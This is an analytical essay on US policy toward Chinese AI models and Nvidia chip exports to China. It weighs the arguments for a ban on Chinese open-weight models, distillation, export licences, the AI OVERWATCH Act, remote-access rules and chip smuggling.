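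On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups published a letter defending open-weight models. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. They argued that open models lower costs, let businesses control their own data and keep a few providers from dominating AI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They admitted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall a model once it is published, but said defenders need strong models to withstand attackers who have them. They wanted governments to handle unlawful copying through targeted laws and contracts rather than broad limits on distillation.

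In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Jensen Huang, then running Nvidia, called the Chinese models "excellent" and said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. He wanted Anthropic to treat distillation as a breach of its terms of use and go to court. Sobolik replies that occasional lawsuits can't deter companies with Xi's backing, and that sanctions and export controls should ensure companies lose more from distillation than they gain. Sobolik has the better argument about deterrence, since an American judgment would be hard to collect in Beijing. But sanctions need good evidence too, and advocates quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) warned that treating distillation as theft could restrict models that developers had built independently.

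More broadly, Sobolik accuses American companies of a "not in my backyard" (NIMBY) attitude, in which they support a tough line on China in theory but fight any measure that costs them money. He cites reports that Nike and Coca-Cola lobbied against the Uyghur forced labour bill in 2020, and Apple's campaign to use memory chips from CXMT, which the Pentagon calls a Chinese military company. He traces the habit to a "Hamiltonian" tradition of treating trade as a force for peace, and recalls the American merchants who helped sell opium to China in the 1840s. He thinks Americans have to choose how much prosperity to give up for safety.

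Nvidia fits the charge well, because anyone running open models needs chips. But companies on the other side have money at stake too. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from a ban on cheap Chinese competitors, and Axios counted them among the labs lobbying to shut those models out. OpenAI then signed the letter anyway, though Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic didn't. Commercial interest is a reason to check a company's claims, but Sobolik applies that test mainly to the companies he disagrees with.

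He doesn't side with the government against every company, though. In February 2026 he objected to treating Anthropic like a Chinese company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and by early March the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. That label had previously been given only to companies from adversary nations, such as Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026). Contracting and national security specialists told Bloomberg that the decision could set a dangerous precedent for innovative companies. Sobolik's objection fits the rest of his work, in which he defines the opponent by its ties to the CCP.

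### Would a ban work?

Sobolik suggests banning Chinese open-weight models, partly because distillation is difficult to catch as it happens. He repeated the call later in August on a radio show, in *China's AI Theft Threatens America's Edge in the AI Race*. He cites the precedent of Huawei, whose equipment Washington kept out of new networks and paid to remove from old ones.

Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, raised the possibility that a ban on these models would be nearly impossible to enforce. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) shares Sobolik's alarm, and its joint report with the select committee on China shows the same difficulty. A model is much harder to find than a radio mast because someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose where it came from.

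A ban could still change what large companies do. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, all briefed the committees on their use of Chinese models. Companies like these would probably obey the law, but criminals and foreign users wouldn't. The committees describe attacks on South Korean banks this autumn in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They also report that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, released the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks despite already being on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

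The security benefit of avoiding a Chinese model depends on how a company would use it. A Chinese app may send the user's data to China, but a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers can keep the data there, which weakens the comparison with Huawei. The remaining worry is hidden behaviour, because the House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. That is a good reason to keep them out of power grids and defence work, but a weaker reason to stop a small shop from using one to write product descriptions.

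Sobolik concedes that action against Chinese models could threaten "thousands of small businesses" that rely on free or cheap ones, and he doesn't propose a replacement in the essay. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee found that no American open-weight model gives customers the price and performance they want. A ban today would therefore probably leave many of these businesses with weaker or more expensive alternatives.

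The committees also say that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical national security areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cite Zhipu's model, which an American developer found in September to be about as good at building complete cyber exploits as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. That gap is only slightly under six months, but anyone could download Zhipu's model, while Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release.

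The government has so far restricted particular uses of the models but has not banned them. Besides the DeepSeek order, the Commerce Department in November tightened the rules on renting American chips remotely. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees' 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. She does not list a general ban among them. Anthropic has made it harder for users to extract its models' reasoning, which may do more against distillation than banning the resulting models.

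Sobolik thought in August that the open letter had persuaded the administration to hold back. Corporate lobbying may have helped, but an earlier decision suggests that Trump already had a diplomatic reason to wait. In June, before K3 and the letter, officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

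### One race or several

Critics of the race framing doubt that there is a single prize. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, describes three contests: to build the most capable models, to spread AI at home and to spread it abroad. He also thinks China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on other measures of progress because of limits on their industry and Beijing's priorities.

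Sobolik partly agrees, since his memo describes two countries with different strategies. But he also claims that the winner of the AI race will dominate "all downstream industries, including robotics", and his own figures are evidence against this. America led in chips and computing while China installed more factory robots and moved ahead in humanoid robots. A lead in the most advanced AI may eventually bring dominance in downstream industries, but it had not done so when he wrote.

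Another objection is that if each side believes second place means subjugation, each has a reason to skip safety tests that might delay a release. Sobolik can answer that Beijing chose to compete. In 2017 China's State Council called AI a "new focus of international competition" and aimed to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030, so Americans wouldn't end the rivalry by describing it differently. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the race is only a metaphor, but it doesn't show that either government has to compete without agreed safety limits.

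The distinction between contests matters most for his proposed ban on Chinese models in America. The ban might protect the income of the labs building the most advanced systems. It would also make AI more expensive for some American businesses, which could slow its spread at home. It would change little abroad. Sobolik expects countries such as the United Arab Emirates to take both American computing power and Chinese robots, and a ban in the United States would give them no reason to stop.

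## Why does he oppose selling Nvidia chips to China?

Sobolik opposes selling Nvidia's AI chips to China because he thinks Chinese companies would use them to catch up without becoming dependent on America. He also argues that the Chinese military wants the chips, that a government share of the revenue gives Washington a bad reason to approve sales, and that Nvidia does well enough without China. He has made this case since July 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20. The administration later approved the much more powerful H200, but Beijing let in only a limited number, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

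### From the H20 to the H200

On 28 July 2025, soon after the administration dropped its April block on the H20, a group of 20 people with backgrounds in national security policy wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking the government to keep the chip out of China (Belanger, 2025, *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs*). Sobolik was one of them. In August the administration agreed to license the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

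Nvidia had weakened the H20 for the Chinese market, but on 8 December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy the more powerful H200, this time in return for a 25 per cent cut. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* (2025), an editorial from a paper that usually favours free trade, asked why he would give away one of America's main technological advantages. In January 2026 BIS opened the way for the sales by agreeing to consider licences case by case. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, then pressed his staff to approve licences faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

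Shipments were still slow because Beijing also had to approve them. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) explained in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

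Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in its third quarter. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave that figure on 17 November and said the company's forecasts no longer included such sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If an H200 costs about $30,000, that is roughly 80,000 chips.

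### Would sales make China dependent?

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Aaron Ginn published an op-ed called "Don't Surrender China's AI Market". As Sobolik summarises it, Ginn thought that selling H20s would make Beijing rely on Washington for the most critical technologies of the century. Sobolik replied in *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*, a letter to the Wall Street Journal, that Ginn was ignoring decades of experience. American companies have accused Chinese firms of stealing their technology in telecoms, self-driving cars, cranes and semiconductors. The Chinese firms then sell their own versions abroad below the market price, and America ends up depending on China.

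That history is a weak guide to chip sales. A company that buys an H20 doesn't learn how to mass-produce the chip by owning one. China's main difficulty is manufacturing, which depends on machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands. Chinese engineers could also have taken Nvidia chips apart years ago.

Beijing's own conduct is much better evidence against Ginn, because it suggests that China won't let itself become dependent on Nvidia. In December 2025, a Wall Street Journal commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited reports that China was considering $70 billion in new incentives for its chipmakers. China was also limiting how many foreign chips state-funded data centres could buy. Lawfare, a national security publication, reported that Beijing discouraged its labs from buying H200s, even though they beat the Chinese alternatives, to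 push demand toward Chinese chips.

Sobolik at first saw Beijing's reluctance as a bargaining tactic. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow the H20, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to discuss possible "backdoor access" to its chips. Sobolik found the timing revealing. "I think they're trying to shake Nvidia down," he said in Daily Caller News Foundation's *How Trump's China Chips Gambit Could Backfire*, and he guessed that they wanted better chips or more of the underlying technology. But Trump then offered a far better chip and Beijing held back most of those too, so it was probably protecting Chinese chipmakers all along. That supports Sobolik's argument about dependence, but it also makes the sales less dangerous than he feared, since chips that Beijing refuses can't help anyone in China.

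Nvidia's defenders reply that a ban helps Beijing move Chinese labs onto domestic chips, because labs that can't buy American chips have to buy Huawei's and help improve them. Once H200s were on offer, ByteDance and Tencent could ask their government to let them buy some, and in August it partly agreed. But China is short of chips, so Huawei can probably sell everything it makes, and Nvidia's sales would take little money away from it. Those sales could still slow Huawei down, because engineers who keep using Nvidia's software have less reason to get Huawei's working well, though nobody has shown how large that effect is.

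White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the H20 differently, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation that competitors to the chip were already available in China. If so, selling it gave China little. But a chip that China can easily replace won't make China dependent either, so the administration couldn't rely fully on both arguments. China has no large supply of chips as good as the H200, so buyers would have more reason to depend on it but would also gain more from it.

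### The army and the government's cut

In the August interview, Sobolik also said that the People's Liberation Army "has tried and is trying" to get H20s for its AI systems. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, explained there that the H20 is attractive because it is good at inference, which an army needs to use its models. Tian (2026) made a similar complaint about Nvidia's security record more than a year later in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*.

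Desai answered that Nvidia still needed a licence for each sale, which let officials protect national security. That protection depends on officials knowing where a chip ends up, and a Chinese company can hardly refuse its own army. But an army can do a lot with a few thousand chips, and it could probably get that many through smugglers or rented servers even if Washington banned all sales. The military argument strongly supports checking buyers and tracking chips, but it is less useful for deciding whether China's commercial labs should have 80,000 chips or two million.

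Sobolik objects to the revenue share because it gives the government a financial reason to approve chip sales to China, which he told the Daily Caller News Foundation was "a really bad incentive". The 15 per cent cut also poses a legal problem, because it looks a lot like a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. For the H200, the government planned to route the chips through the United States and collect the money as a tariff.

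The cut is a small financial incentive, since a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, a tiny share of the federal budget. Sobolik would have predicted Kessler's reported pressure on his staff, but the wish for calm relations with Beijing explains it at least as well. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). This episode fits Sobolik's wider complaint that Trump trades away security for deals better than it fits the point about revenue.

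### Can Nvidia do without China?

Neil Chilson argued in May 2026 that tighter controls would make American companies less competitive and could make America lose the AI race. Sobolik answered that both claims assume there is no real trade-off between security and doing business with adversaries. He also argued that Nvidia, at least, wasn't suffering. In February Jensen Huang had boasted that demand for computing was "growing exponentially" and called Nvidia's Blackwell chips "the king of inference today".

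Nvidia's direct sales to China support Sobolik's case. The company's total revenue in the third quarter was $115.8 billion, as Xinhua reported in November, so the $2.4 billion from China was about 2 per cent of it. Losing that share won't hold back research at a company that doubled its sales in a year, although the usual argument against Sobolik is that Nvidia spends its profits on research and needs every large market to stay ahead. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding China was "a disservice to our country".

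Nvidia's chips also reach Chinese companies through rentals in other countries, and critics trace as much as 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies expects the new limits on such rentals to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That would be 10 to 13 per cent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. So Nvidia still relied on Chinese demand when Huang was boasting in February.

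Kress says that overall revenue won't fall, because other customers are already waiting for the newer chips. If she is right, Sobolik's argument holds even with this larger loss, and a chip sold to China is, for now, one that an American or allied buyer has to wait for. His argument weakens if demand elsewhere falls and Nvidia has chips to spare.

### How many chips would matter?

The Institute for Progress, the think tank whose production figures Feith gave the Senate, estimated that selling China two million or more chips would cut America's lead in compute from over 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. Selling a few hundred thousand would still leave a large lead.

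Feith's figures for 2026 are the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips for America and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. An H200 does about two-fifths as much of the 16-bit arithmetic common in training as a B300 does. By this rough measure, two million H200s would equal about 800,000 B300s, at least five times Huawei's output for the year.

| H200s sold to China | Equivalent in B300s | American lead over China |
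|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43 to 111 times |
| 80,000 | 32,000 | 36 to 73 times |
| 300,000 | 120,000 | 25 to 38 times |
| 2 million | 800,000 | 7 to 8 times |

These calculations leave out other Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips and the chips each country already had, and they count all American production as America's own. They support the institute's view that volume matters most. But they suggest its lowest figure is too pessimistic for 2026, since China would need about 14 million H200s to cut the American lead to 1.2 times.

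The sales that took place barely changed the balance of chips between the two countries. Sobolik could fairly answer that companies, not countries, train models. If one lab got most of those 80,000 chips, it could train a much better model than before, regardless of how many chips Americans had in total. That is a good reason to worry about who gets the chips as well as how many Nvidia sells, but it doesn't show that any sale, however small, would end America's lead.

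### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Sobolik's letter about Chilson defended the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say in chip exports. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that the bill was a sound framework. He listed its main requirements, including notice to Congress before the government approves an export and verifiable safeguards against military use. Alperovitch himself wanted no licences for advanced chips at all, and compared selling them to selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race.

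The bill passed its House committee by an "overwhelming" bipartisan majority, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter from its supporters. In July Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate version of the annual defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final version. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the terms:

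- No company could sell chips of Blackwell calibre to China for at least 18 months.
- Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.
- The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

Congress had not passed the package by 5 December, but in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire thought it probably would by the end of the year. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, helped write the Biden administration's chip rules.

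The bill would give Sobolik less than he wants. Trump's stated policy already keeps Blackwell chips from China, so the ban would mainly stop him or a successor from changing that policy. The administration could still approve H200 sales case by case. Congress could object, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without sending a measure to the president. Blocking a licence that the president supports would therefore probably take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

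Opponents say the review goes too far. The Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026) accepts the goal of keeping the latest technology from adversaries but warns that a veto for Congress would add gridlock to already complex rules. Thirty days is not a long wait for a sale this sensitive, but if Congress later extended the review to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the uncertainty could put off buyers whom Washington wants to win from Huawei.

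Nvidia's resistance to Banks's bill has weakened. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks said the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill and asked Huang why he now supported it. Nvidia was already under pressure. Tang had reported in November that Huang had resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

### Subsidiaries, rented chips and smuggling

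The headline of Sobolik's letter refers to "starving" China of compute. To do that, Washington would have to block chip shipments to China, stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and bar Chinese labs from renting them through American cloud services.

The subsidiary gap opened in May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing a Biden rule on worldwide chip exports, so Chinese companies could try to buy through branches in other countries. BIS issued guidance in mid-2026 that such branches need a licence too, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Closes Loophole That Allowed Advanced AI Chips to Reach Chinese Firms*. By then McGuire thought Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale for a year, and they don't have to return the chips, as The Blaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands* pointed out. He says one gap remains,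 because the rules don't prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Renting computing power was a bigger business, and legal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing power planned for South-East Asia on five- to seven-year contracts. At least 11 state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries.

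A new BIS rule that covers most of this took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to rate chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s at one data centre or a linked group. A Chinese lab could still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected operators, but training a large model that way would be slow and awkward. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

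The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies' own data centres there are largely exempt. BIS has to enforce the rule, although its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

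Smuggling is harder to stop with a rule because it is already illegal. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told the senators he believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled into China in 2024. If that is right, smugglers brought in more chips that year than Nvidia legally sold to China in the third quarter of 2026. BIS had about $191 million for all its work in fiscal 2025, less than 4% of the estimated value of those chips.

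Huang could not or would not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire says it reportedly kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating. McGuire calls the affair at least a massive compliance failure and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

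Congress may attach two more measures to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Nvidia has also said it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track Nvidia's processors for government audits. Tracking would help BIS find a missing chip, but an inspector would still need the local government's permission to look for it there. Malaysia says it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls, though its law allows companies to re-export chips.
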